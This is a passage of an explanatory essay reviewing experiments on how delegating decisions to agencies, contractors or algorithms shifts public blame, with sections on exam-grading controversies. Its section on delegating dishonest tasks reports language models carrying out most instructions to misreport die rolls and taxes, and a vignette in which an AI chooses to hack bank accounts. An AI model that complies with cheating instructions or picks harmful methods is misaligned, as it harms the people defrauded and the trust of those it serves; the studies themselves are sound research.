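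The formula probably understates delegators' responsibility because it compares them with the average first player, who is often unfair, although every first player could have guaranteed the fair split. Compared with choosing the fair split, delegating raises the risk of an unfair one from zero to 40 per cent, which makes the delegator's share of responsibility 40 per cent. The receivers' figure of a quarter lies between the two results. Dennis Thompson's test of cause is stricter than either calculation, since the harm would not have happened if the first player had chosen the fair split.

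### Delegates who could not prevent the harm

The formula predicts blame less accurately when the delegate is powerless. In a later extension of the Zurich game, the delegate could choose only between two unfair splits. Delegating therefore guaranteed an unfair outcome, and under the formula the first player should have carried all the blame. Receivers still punished the delegate more than when the first player picked an unfair split directly. First players who delegated lost less to punishment and earned more. The delegate avoided the extra punishment only when the role was limited to starting a random draw between the two splits.

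It seems that a person can attract blame by making any visible choice, even one that could not have avoided the harm. A health minister could cut a region's budget so far that one of its two hospitals has to close, and let the regional board choose which one. If local people reason like the players in this game, some of their anger will go to the board.

Using an intermediary can reduce a person's punishment even when nobody can punish the intermediary. In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman 2011), a first player either divided $10 with a poorer player or sold the right to divide it to an intermediary for between $5 and $10. The intermediary could not refuse and had to keep at least the price paid. An outside observer, who received a fixed $5, could then reduce the first player's earnings at no cost, but not the intermediary's. When the price was $10, the intermediary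 had to keep all the money, so the poorer player got nothing, just as if the first player had kept it all. Yet observers took $5.22 from first players who kept the $10 directly and only $4.30 from those who sold for $10.

That is a reduction of about 18 per cent, whereas in the Zurich experiment delegating to a person with a free choice reduced punishment by about 69 per cent. The designs differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that delegation protects the delegator best when the delegate has a real choice and can be punished instead.

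The smaller effect also depends on the setting. In Coffman's Taking Game, using an intermediary made no reliable difference ($4.08 without one and $3.67 with one, when the first player gained $10). Perhaps the word "sell" had made the original transaction look like ordinary business, or perhaps taking money is so much worse than keeping it that nobody cares whether an intermediary was used. Coffman then tried a third wording that involved no sale, with 24 participants. The intermediary again helped first players who gained $10, but the results at $9 were mixed, and there was no sign of an effect at $8 or less.

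Some of the leniency may have come from sympathy with sellers. Participants played every role in turn, and those who sold the game as first player punished selling less harshly as observer. Observers who expected a sale to leave the money less equally divided were still more lenient towards first players who sold, so ignorance of the consequences does not explain the leniency.

The "reward" in Coffman's title refers to a separate study of charity, in which people rewarded a donation less when the wording drew attention to the organisation between the donor and the person helped. Delegation can therefore reduce the credit a minister receives as well as the blame. Fiorina's argument for delegating is strongest if delegation reduces blame more than credit, but these experiments do not measure the two on a common scale.

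Delegation may also change how people behave when nobody is threatening to punish them. In Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber's *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), players repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher interpret this as a diffusion of responsibility, in which the person who delegates feels less responsible and the agent feels they are only carrying out orders.

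In the Zurich versions without punishment, 65 per cent of groups ended up with the unfair split when first players could not delegate and 80 per cent did when they could, but each version had only about 35 groups, so the difference could be due to chance. The effect may be stronger when players can choose the delegate, because they can look for someone who will do the unpleasant thing without being told. First players in Zurich had to accept a randomly assigned stranger, while Hamman and colleagues let players hire their delegates. Ministers appoint the heads of agencies and companies select their contractors, so the hiring game is probably the better guide to how delegation affects the people subject to their decisions.

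### From student players to ministers and firms

Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objects that such games may not measure blame, since players might not regard an unequal split as blameworthy. Coffman's data give this objection some support. Observers imposed 844 punishments in the main game, and 409 of them made the first player's earnings exactly equal to another player's. Someone who merely prefers equal shares would do the same. But that preference cannot fully explain the Zurich results, because the first and second players there both held 9 points after an unfair split. Receivers took three times as much from a delegate who chose the split as from the delegator, so they cared about who had made the choice.

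The players also knew far more than the public usually does. Each receiver could see who had chosen what, and nobody disputed it. Outside the laboratory, people may not know that an agency made the decision, and may blame the minister because they recognise no other name.

In the Zurich experiments, the delegate could not answer back, and the first player could not interfere after handing over the choice. Either action could have caused blame reversion, so the experiments probably overstate how safe delegation is. Having a spokesperson announce the decision is not sure protection either. Garofalo and Rott found that receivers punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more heavily when the spokesperson announced an unfair split and there was room to shift blame.

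In other ways, results from the game may underestimate how much delegating protects people from blame. Since a Zurich delegate knew nothing the first player did not, receivers had little reason to think the first player had delegated to get a better decision. A minister who delegates to engineers can say that they know more about gas depots, and will often be right. The harm in the game is different too. A player who picks the unfair split knows exactly who will lose and profits from it, but most officials who face an inquiry took a risk that went wrong, and the argument is about whether they were careful enough.

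A first player could lose at most 21 francs, and participants in the punishment sessions earned an average of 22.90 francs, including a show-up fee. A minister, by contrast, may lose a career and has advisers to help avoid blame. The decision-maker was also chosen at random from among the players, whereas voters may expect a minister who sought the job to answer for a decision even if someone else signed the licence.

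Most of the evidence about firms is by analogy. According to *Lucas Coffman*, a profile by the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, people think less badly of a firm that brings in an outsider to dismiss staff, and blame Apple less when it outsources the production of iPods. Bartling and Fischbacher found that the McShane Group, which supplies temporary executives to firms in financial trouble, openly advertised this protection. It said its executives could take the unpopular decisions and leave, so that the permanent leader would arrive "untainted by any residual negative feelings toward his or her predecessor".

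## Survey experiments on agencies and contractors

Survey experiments on delegation come closer to the public's situation than the Zurich game does, because participants know only what they read in a short text about who ran a failed service. Researchers randomly vary that information and compare how much participants blame politicians.

### Damaged streets in Normaltown

*Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) reports an online experiment of this kind with 1,000 people in England. Participants imagined living in a place called Normaltown, where elected local politicians use taxes to pay for street maintenance. They looked at three photographs of streets with dangerous or fast-worsening damage and rated the streets' quality at an average of 8.6 out of 100.

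Participants then read information from the council's website. One group of 250 read nothing about who managed street maintenance. The other groups, also of 250 each, read that the politicians managed it day to day, that a unit inside the council did, or that a private company did under contract. Everyone then rated how far the politicians were to blame, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely), for matters such as the budget, the standards and the state of the streets in the photographs.

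| Who managed the service | Average blame of politicians | Change from no information | Change from politicians managing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 75.4 | – | −5.2 |
| Politicians | 80.6 | +5.2 | – |
| Unit inside the council | 76.4 | +1.0 (could be chance) | −4.2 |
| Private company | 77.9 | +2.5 (could be chance) | −2.7 (could be chance) |

Participants blamed politicians 5.2 points more when they read that the politicians managed the repairs themselves than when they had no information. When the website named an internal unit instead, blame was 4.2 points lower than when the politicians were in charge. Delegation therefore removed most of the extra blame that came from personal involvement, but it didn't reduce blame below the level with no information.

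Pointing to the roads department can help a council leader whom residents already associate with the roads, but a leader whom nobody associates with them has no reason to raise the subject. Blame was at least slightly higher with all three descriptions than when respondents received no information, and James and colleagues suggest that any mention of who runs a service may prompt people to think about who is at fault. Few English councils advertise their politicians' involvement. Of 20 randomly chosen council websites, only one presented politicians as active in managing street maintenance day to day, while 16 described delegation within the council.

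### Do contractors reduce blame?

The result for the private company was unexpected because Hood's typology includes using the market as an agency strategy. James and colleagues interpret it as partial blame reversion, in which people blame politicians for choosing a private firm. English politicians and contractors had argued publicly about who was responsible for various failures. In a 2012 poll, 40 per cent of people were concerned about private companies' involvement in public services, compared with 27 per cent for charities and voluntary organisations.

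In *A cross-cultural replication of "Citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, Walker, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the original Western context, Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, contracting out did reduce blame of politicians. Delegation typically had weaker effects in the two East Asian samples, as Walker and colleagues had predicted based on cultural differences. People there may expect leaders to answer for whatever happens under their authority, and so still blame politicians for a contractor's mistakes.

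The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The English estimate was also of less blame with a contractor in charge than with politicians in charge. Its margin of error, calculated from the published statistics, runs from a reduction of 6.3 points to an increase of 0.9, so the data did not rule out a useful effect. With 250 people in each group and answers that varied this much, an experiment would detect a true reduction of 2.7 points less than a third of the time. If the replication divided its 3,600 participants evenly among the same four descriptions, and their answers varied as much, it would detect a reduction of that size about four times in five.

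The original experiment also did not show that an internal unit protects politicians better than a contractor does. James and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the reductions of 4.2 and 2.7 points do not differ significantly from each other, so there may be no difference for blame reversion to explain. Distrust of private firms could still matter, but sample size alone can account for the change in the result.

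American experiments mostly agree with the replication. *Study shows governments escape blame by contracting services such as prisoner transport* (University of Kansas, 2023) describes an experiment in which Zach Mohr and colleagues had more than 1,000 people read about a killing during a prisoner transport. Participants blamed the government less if a contractor was in charge. They blamed it more if the victim was another prisoner rather than a bystander, which Mohr attributes to the greater control a government should have in that situation.

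Lee and Kim (2024), in *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?*, found a similar reduction in blame among more than 1,500 Americans when a public-private partnership delivered the failed service. Involving citizens in the service's design also reduced blame of a government that ran the service alone, but not of one that used a partnership. In an earlier experiment, *Citizen Attributions of Blame in Third-Party Governance*, Marvel and Girth (2015) found only mixed support for the idea that contractors and longer chains of command protect politicians by making them seem less in control.

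Contracting out can also protect a government when a service works but treats people unequally. In a 2024 study of 1,034 US residents, Hung and Porumbescu found that using a contractor, an agency strategy in Hood's terms, shifted some but not all of the responsibility for unequal provision from the government to the contractor. Justifying the inequality as the result of an effort to improve efficiency did not change whom participants blamed.

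### When the politician keeps control

The contractors and council units in these experiments managed the service, but Hill tested whether a legislature can escape blame by delegating to an agency that has no real choice. Participants read short accounts of a legislature and an administrative agency, and directly rated how much blame each deserved. Participants blamed the legislature significantly less when it delegated to the agency than when it caused the outcome itself, even when the agency was effectively powerless to change the outcome.

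Politicians can therefore keep control of a decision and still avoid some of the blame for it, at least when nobody disputes their account. *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) examined press coverage, where agencies and opponents can respond, and found that governments attract less blame when the body they delegate to is independent of their control.

American judges often argue that presidential control makes agencies accountable to the public, because voters can hold the president responsible for what they do. Feinstein (2024), in *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion*, tested whether the public agrees, with answers from 5,387 people. Participants read about a federal bank regulator considering a new policy and rated from 1 to 7 how accountable it was to "people like you". Some versions explained that the president chose the regulator's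 leaders and could dismiss them at will, and that the White House had to approve its proposals. The regulator's average rating was 3.43 in these versions and 3.82 in versions that did not mention presidential control. In a further test, none of the three powers made a detectable difference by itself.

Feinstein measured perceived accountability rather than blame, and nothing had gone wrong in the story. Still, the results suggest that people do not readily hold the politician above an agency responsible for what the agency does. This may partly explain why a legislature can keep control of an agency and still seem less to blame for its decisions.

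Naming the official responsible for a failure helps a forum know whom to question, but it can also protect the politician who set the programme's budget. Bertelli and Van Ryzin (2020), in *Heuristics and political accountability in complex governance*, asked 1,105 US adults about failures in two federal programmes, small-business lending and agricultural inspection. When participants could identify the administrator responsible, they tended to blame the incumbent politician less and became more willing to vote for that politician.

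A politician who did not delegate blame in advance may get similar protection by punishing the agency afterwards. *The blame-avoiding effect of sanction-based accountability and its boundary conditions* reports survey experiments with 1,677 participants, who blamed an overseer less if it punished the body it oversaw. The effect was stronger when outcomes were getting worse and weaker when people distrusted the overseer. A minister who dismisses an agency head may therefore be both enforcing accountability and avoiding blame.

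### How much the effects matter

The effects in the English experiment were small. Delegating to the internal unit reduced politicians' blame scores by 4.2 points, a fifth of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores varied), which was about 21 points. Politicians who delegated to the unit still scored 76 out of 100 for blame. The four descriptions together explained about 1 per cent of the variation in participants' answers.

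Delegating to a person reduced the first player's punishment by about 69 per cent in the Zurich game, while in Normaltown it reduced blame of politicians by about 5 per cent. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but how much was delegated could also explain much of the gap. The first player in Zurich handed over the whole decision, whereas the politicians in Normaltown still funded the service and had chosen who would manage it.

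James and colleagues argue that even a modest reduction can help politicians, because people usually have to be very dissatisfied before they complain or vote in protest. Their experiment did not measure either response. *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes* (Albrecht, Korac and colleagues, 2025) reports a later German experiment that gives some idea of how judgements about responsibility affect the demand for consequences. The 2,277 participants saw a report on street cleanliness in an invented town. In one version residents' satisfaction had fallen from 95 to 80 per cent, and in the other it had risen from 80 to 95.

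After the fall, participants rated the cleaning service more responsible than the mayor (4.73 versus 4.19 on a seven-point scale). Each extra point of responsibility assigned to the mayor was associated with about 0.6 of a point more support for holding the mayor to account. The Normaltown unit reduced blame by 4.2 points out of 100, equivalent to 0.25 of a point on a seven-point scale. If the same relationship holds there, that reduction would lower the demand for consequences by only about 0.15 of a point.

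In the German data, participants who considered the cleaning service more responsible were also slightly more inclined to hold the mayor to account. This is only a correlation, and some people may be harsher on everyone. But it is a reason to doubt that politicians and agencies divide a fixed amount of blame between them. Even if a mayor persuades residents that the cleaners are at fault, they may still hold the mayor to account.

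Delegation may matter more when a failure is expensive and nationally prominent. In *Blame Attribution and Blame Shifting to International Organizations*, Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025) asked 1,724 people in Germany to choose between pairs of invented parties, whose policies and circumstances varied at random. A taxpayer-funded bank rescue reduced support for governing parties by 18 per cent on average. European Union involvement in supervising banks offset 11 per cent, apparently more than half of the loss. The researchers had considered Germany a hard test because Germans are relatively favourable to the EU and already have a national bank regulator independent of the government.

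Participants in that experiment saw who supervised the banks each time they compared two parties. A real government would first have to tell voters who did, and opponents could dispute its account. An experiment in Kenya by Abouharb, Brown and colleagues (2024) found that blaming the International Monetary Fund, an international lender, for economic reforms had a significant but small effect on support for the government.

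Contracting out may also remove more credit than blame, which would weaken Fiorina's argument for delegation. In an American experiment reported in *Private Contracting and Citizen Attitudes Toward Local Government*, participants blamed local government for a contractor's failures more readily than they praised it for a contractor's successes. In the gas depot example, the minister would lose 20 by deciding in person. If delegating left the minister with 80 per cent of the blame and only 40 per cent of the credit, the loss would be 56 (40 in credit minus 96 in blame).

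Negativity bias could produce the same asymmetry without any contractor, so the experiment does not prove that contracting out causes it. But the experiment also found that people were less likely to connect a contractor's work with the government, and that this lowered their opinion of the government's performance. A council that contracts out a usually reliable service may therefore lose more support in ordinary years than it saves when something goes wrong.

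## Experiments in which the delegate or adviser is an algorithm

An official can also hand a decision to an algorithm, or follow its advice, and say afterwards that the computer got it wrong. Legal scholars and ethicists worry that an official who follows the algorithm may escape blame for a mistake, and that one who overrules it may attract extra blame, because the file contains a precise-looking number that the official chose to ignore. The law professor Harry Surden argues that judges therefore have reason to follow risk scores, much as officials have reason to follow expert commissions on early parole.

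### A judge who frees a drunk driver

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested both worries on 2,765 Americans. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In one version the judge decided alone. In the others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge from 1 to 10.

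Participants blamed the judge more when there had been advice, whether or not the judge took it. Blame was higher by about 9 per cent of the scale when the judge agreed with the algorithm, and by about 6 per cent when the judge overruled it, than when the judge decided alone. The difference between these two figures could be due to chance, and whether the advice came from the algorithm or the probation officer made no clear difference. Participants blamed the algorithm for its bad advice, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result.

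These effects were small and had no detectable influence on whether participants would vote for the judge. In a later sample of 1,423 people, Ozer and colleagues found no significant difference between a judge who decided alone and one who had an algorithm's advice. The safest reading is that the advice neither protected the judge nor made overruling it riskier. However, the participants who most trusted experts blamed a judge who overruled the algorithm about 33 per cent more than those who trusted experts least, so a professional tribunal might be harsher than the public.

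Responses in the later sample also suggested why agreeing with an algorithm doesn't reduce blame. Participants who read that the judge had agreed were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and people who said this assigned more blame. This belief accounted for about two thirds of the small rise in blame after agreement. One participant said of judges that "they hold the office". However, participants answered all these questions after learning of the death, so some may have first decided to blame the judge and then found fault with the method.

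The experiment also covers only one kind of mistake. If a judge follows an algorithm and jails a harmless person, nobody can see the mistake, because nobody can know what that person would have done if released.

### Algorithms in public services

Public bodies seem to gain little protection from blame when an algorithm makes the decision. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands on discrimination by algorithms and by human officials. Participants held the public organisation no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated than when an official had. They held it more responsible if it had developed the algorithm in-house than if an outside developer had. Using an outside developer may therefore reduce blame more than using an algorithm does, which fits the American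 evidence that people blame governments less when contractors are involved.

By contrast, *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* reports an experiment in which 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made the decision or assisted with it. The two experiments differ in country and type of failure, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. People may see discrimination as a sign that somebody designed the system badly, but see an ordinary error as a malfunction that nobody could have prevented.

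Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, studied who people think should answer for an algorithm before anything has gone wrong. They asked 978 people in China to imagine that an AI system calculates their welfare payment and staff then confirm it. The descriptions varied who had to explain the system's decisions (the AI itself, its developers or the officials operating it) and who supervised them (political leaders, experts or citizens). Participants rated the arrangement most legitimate when the officials had to explain the decisions and least legitimate when the AI did. They preferred supervision by citizens and, to the researchers' surprise, had least confidence in experts.

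The differences were very small. Having officials answer instead of developers raised trust by about 0.15 of a standard deviation, and the advantage of humans over AI was even smaller. Wang and colleagues expect stronger preferences after a real failure. They also suggest that Chinese participants may distrust experts because many experts have ties to the government, so the result on experts may not apply elsewhere.

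### What decision-makers expect

Even if an algorithm gives officials little protection from blame, they may act as though it protects them. Judges in Kentucky could already see a risk score from 0 to 24 for each defendant when a new policy took effect in June 2011. A score of 14 or more counted as high risk, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. The policy recommended that judges not set money bail, a sum that defendants must post to leave jail, for anyone at low or moderate risk.

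*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of information. If judges use an algorithm only to predict behaviour, a recommendation that tells them nothing new about the defendant should not change their decisions. But if they worry about blame, such a recommendation may make them more lenient, because whoever designed it will share the blame for a bad release.

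Decisions without money bail rose by 50 per cent for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom there was no new recommendation. Some of this rise came from the information in the risk scores, because the policy also required judges to consider them, and judges had previously used them in only about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the border between moderate and high risk.

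Albright did not measure fear of blame, however, and other motives could produce the same pattern. Judges decide bail in minutes, so they may have followed the recommendation to save effort, or because they knew the state wanted them to. A Kentucky judge could also defend a release by citing official policy, whereas the judge in the drunk-driving experiment had only an adviser's opinion to cite. The effect on imprisonment may also have been small. The American Constitution Society (2018), an organisation of lawyers, reports that reforms using risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

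An experiment with 143 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland provides more direct evidence of motive. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), in *Managerial advice-taking*, had them forecast sales of walking aids with help from either a human marketing expert or an AI. Both advisers gave the same poor forecast. Managers whose final forecast was more than 10 per cent off had to justify the error in writing to the board, but some were told they would be excused if they had left the adviser's forecast unchanged.

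| Adviser | Average change to the forecast, no excuse available | Average change, excuse available |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

Managers accepted more of the bad forecast when they could blame a human for it, but not when they could blame an AI. Aschauer and colleagues had predicted this because they thought managers would doubt that a superior would hold a machine responsible. If the managers did have this doubt, they judged the situation much as the American public did in the drunk-driving experiment. Managers who felt more comfortable using the AI were more willing to use it as an excuse. The AI in the experiment was a narrow forecasting tool, and managers might find it easier to shift blame to today's conversational systems.

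The evidence is only suggestive. The difference between the human and the AI adviser narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. After the researchers removed everyone who failed a comprehension test, 56 managers remained in the versions with an excuse and 87 in the others. If the test removed more people from the harder versions, the remaining groups may not be fully comparable.

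Two other papers also give little evidence that people readily use algorithms to avoid blame. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine*, found that 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany were somewhat more willing to delegate dismissals than promotions to an algorithm. But their general dislike of algorithms outweighed the wish to avoid blame. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether decision-makers follow an algorithm more than a human expert when other evidence contradicts the advice. They found no such tendency in three Dutch studies, one with 1,345 civil servants. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm at the Dutch tax authority, which may have made them unusually wary.

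### Delegating dishonest tasks to AI

People may also be more willing to do something wrong when they can delegate it to an algorithm. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants observe ten die rolls in private and paid them one cent for each point they reported, so lying was profitable. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine. Among those who delegated, honesty depended heavily on how explicit their instructions to the machine had to be.

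| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | about 95% |
| Told the machine exactly what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data from which the machine would learn | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were almost the same when participants could choose whether to delegate. They faced no punishment for lying, so Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. A person who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "report a six". Vague instructions to an agency may spare a minister the same discomfort, because the minister can ask for a licence to be granted quickly without ordering anyone to skip an inspection.

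When participants instead wrote instructions in ordinary language, about 25 per cent asked for some cheating, a share similar to that among participants who had to give exact rules. In the die-roll task, it was not clear that they asked for more cheating from machines than from people. The human and AI agents differed mainly in how often they obeyed instructions to cheat fully. Across the die-roll task and a similar one about tax, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of these instructions, although they lost money by refusing. The AI models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task.

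Those models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models would comply. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions considerably reduced compliance even in these models. The findings about the dial should hold for longer because they concern what people ask for, and the first experiments did not use language models.

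Observers do not necessarily accept a machine as an excuse for unfairness. In the Zurich game, receivers took away fewer points in total when a die had made the unfair choice, but people seem to judge a language model's choice differently. According to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people consider an unfair division of money even less acceptable when a machine makes it on someone's behalf than when a human does.

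How much people blame someone who instructs an AI depends on what that person asked for. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how much a user and an AI were to blame after the AI hacked bank accounts. Participants gave the user 87 and the AI 47 when the user had ordered the hacking, but gave the user 50 and the AI 74 when the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the method.

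In the dial experiment, people cheated most when they delegated by setting a goal and leaving the method open. Carro and Lagnado found that this form of delegation also attracts much less blame than an explicit order. However, the user in their story had an innocent aim. Participants might be harsher on someone who expected the AI to break the law, but Carro and Lagnado did not test that case.

A further experiment added the company that had developed the AI. Participants then rated the user as less responsible, especially when the user had only set a goal, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. They judged the developer about equally harshly whether it had ignored safety test results or had never run the tests. A developer that avoids testing so that it can later plead ignorance might therefore avoid little public blame.

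### When the AI cannot be held liable

Courts cannot order an AI system to pay damages, so any blame that people assign to it has to shift to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who receives it, using 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each read two accounts of accidental harm, such as an AI system deleting a firm's data, and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company offering it (the deployer). Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

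In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user. If the deployer answered for the AI as an employer generally answers for an employee, it would have taken on the whole share. Part of this result is arithmetic, because jurors who keep everyone's relative fault the same must raise all the remaining shares. But in 26 of 95 answers, the deployer received less than such a proportional increase would have given it.

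One juror first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI, then 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user once the AI was excluded. If the loss was $100,000, the court deducted the victim's share and each defendant paid only its own share, the deployer would owe $30,000, compared with $55,000 if it had taken on the AI's share, and the victim would recover $75,000 instead of $90,000. Some of these changes may just be second thoughts, since every juror received the same explanation and no comparison group repeated the task without it.

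In an actual lawsuit, a company may do better to deny that the algorithm decided anything. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a class action that families of deceased patients brought in 2023 against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer. The families alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict had systematically refused care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denied wrongdoing and said the algorithm was only a guide and never made coverage decisions.

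### England's exam grades in 2020

The British government cancelled school exams in England in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep the grade distribution similar to previous years, so Ofqual built a statistical model. Teachers proposed grades and ranked their pupils, and for most classes the model set the grades largely according to the school's past results. When A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39 per cent of grades were lower than teachers had proposed.

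Students protested against the algorithm outside the education ministry and called for Williamson to resign. Williamson at first ruled out a reversal, but on 17 August the government and Ofqual let students have their teachers' grades where these were higher. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned on 25 August. The next day Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. That day the government also announced that Jonathan Slater, the education ministry's most senior civil servant, would leave because Johnson wanted new leadership there.

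Johnson's phrase suggested that the model had malfunctioned, although it had largely kept grades in line with earlier years, as Williamson had asked. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, disputed the government's account before a parliamentary committee on 2 September. He said Ofqual had first advised holding exams with social distancing, and that Williamson had decided on calculated grades instead.

The protesters blamed Williamson, the education secretary, as well as the algorithm, much as participants in the drunk-driving experiment blamed both the judge and the algorithm. But the immediate consequences fell on officials, and Williamson kept his post until September 2021. The regulator probably protected him more than the algorithm did, because the regulator had a head who could resign.

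## Coded press coverage of real controversies

Researchers have coded news reports to measure how much blame appeared in the press each day over two British exam failures, in Scotland in 2000 and in England in 2002. Coders read every report on a controversy in a fixed set of newspapers and record who blames whom, how harshly, and how the accused reply. Researchers can then check whether blame fell after a minister made a concession, or whether critics began blaming an agency once it had taken over a task. However, ministers choose their own responses, so it is hard to tell what caused a change in blame.

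### The exam failures of 2000 and 2002

The Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA), a newly merged exam body, introduced a new qualification and a new computer system in the same year. In August 2000, results for 16,748 of its roughly 147,000 candidates were missing or incomplete. In 2002, the heads of the exam boards in England moved grade boundaries after a meeting in which they felt the regulator was pressing them to limit top grades. Regrading then improved the overall results of 1,945 students.

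Hood and colleagues expected ministers to follow the stages described earlier. Ministers would first deny the problem, then deny responsibility for it, and accept responsibility only when they could no longer defend either position. Announcing an inquiry into who was responsible counts as the second stage.

To test this staged-response hypothesis, they collected every story on the two failures from six newspapers per country over about 100 days (431 stories for Scotland and 231 for England). They scored each story from 1, when even habitual critics were quiet, to 5, when the government's own supporters had joined in and people were calling for resignations. They combined the number of stories and their scores into a daily blame level, then sorted the replies of ministers and exam bodies into the three stages.

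Ministers did accept full responsibility late, two to three weeks after the controversy began and after trying most of the alternatives. The other responses did not follow the expected order as closely. In both countries, ministers announced an inquiry, a second-stage response, before they denied that there was a serious problem. The SQA's chief executive resigned on the third day, and the English regulator never accepted responsibility.

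Ministers also returned to defences they had already given up. Estelle Morris, the English education secretary, dismissed the regulator's head, William Stubbs, on day 45. Stubbs then accused ministers of interfering, which forced them to issue new denials. Morris resigned on day 71, but ministers began denying the problem again when fewer students than feared turned out to have wrong grades. *Testing times*, the 2009 journal version of the study, describes the hypothesis as "partially upheld".

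That verdict may be too generous to the hypothesis. Hood and colleagues suggest that Scottish ministers could not plausibly deny a problem when thousands of grades were missing. This is reasonable, but if a skipped stage is taken to show only that officials could not have sustained it, little can count against the hypothesis except an early confession, such as the one the SQA made.

The exam dispute of 2020 followed the expected order more closely. Kippin and Cairney (2021) describe in *The standardisation process failed during the COVID-19 exams fiasco* how all four UK governments defended their standardised grades and then quickly abandoned them. But a government can drop a policy without accepting responsibility for it, as Boris Johnson did when he blamed the algorithm.

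### Estimating the next day's blame

Hood and colleagues also estimated whether each ministerial response changed the level of blame on the following day. In simplified form, their model is

*B*ₜ = *μ* + *φ*(*B*ₜ₋₁ − *μ*) + *ωX*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ.

Here *B*ₜ is today's blame, *μ* is its usual level, and *φ* is the share of yesterday's excess over that level that carries over to today. *X*ₜ₋₁ is 1 if the minister made a particular response yesterday and 0 otherwise, *ω* is the effect of that response, and *e*ₜ is random variation. *φ* was 0.58 in Scotland and 0.86 in England. Under the model, if blame were 100 points above its usual level, about 2 of those points would remain after a week in Scotland and about 35 in England.

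None of the eleven Scottish responses tested had a detectable effect. In England, seven of twelve did, although two of those made matters worse. For scale, the average daily level in Scotland was about 18 points.

| Day | What the English education secretary did | Estimated change in the next day's blame |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Denied responsibility and refused an independent inquiry | +28.7 |
| 36 | Denied interfering, refused to reissue grades, ordered some re-marking | +34.1 |
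| 37 | Promised a remedy and launched an independent inquiry | −38.0 |
| 39 | Denied interfering and blamed the regulator | −43.8 |
| 40 | Denied involvement and offered to disclose minutes | −9.1 |
| 45 | Dismissed the regulator's head and promised regrading | None detected |
| 46 | Attacked the dismissed head's complaints | −27.7 |
| 63 | Promised secure university places and money for universities | −15.9 |
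| 71 | Resigned and accepted full responsibility | None detected |

Hood and colleagues point out that four of the five calming responses included an apology or a practical remedy. But the response on day 36, which preceded the largest rise in blame, also included a remedy. They coded the responses on days 36, 39 and 40 the same way, as denial plus remedy, yet blame rose after the first and fell after the other two. The estimates are positive for two days and negative from then on. The same pattern would appear if the story had grown for a few days and then faded regardless of what Morris did. The model accounts for blame that lingers but not for a story that is still growing, so these figures are weak evidence that remedies calm the press.

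A similar problem weakens a simpler comparison, in which blame fell the next day in 50 per cent of cases when Morris had responded and in only 2 per cent when she had not. Ministers respond when blame is high, and blame tends to fall after an unusually bad day, even without a response. When Morris said nothing, there was usually little blame to reduce, and the level barely changed in 87 per cent of cases.

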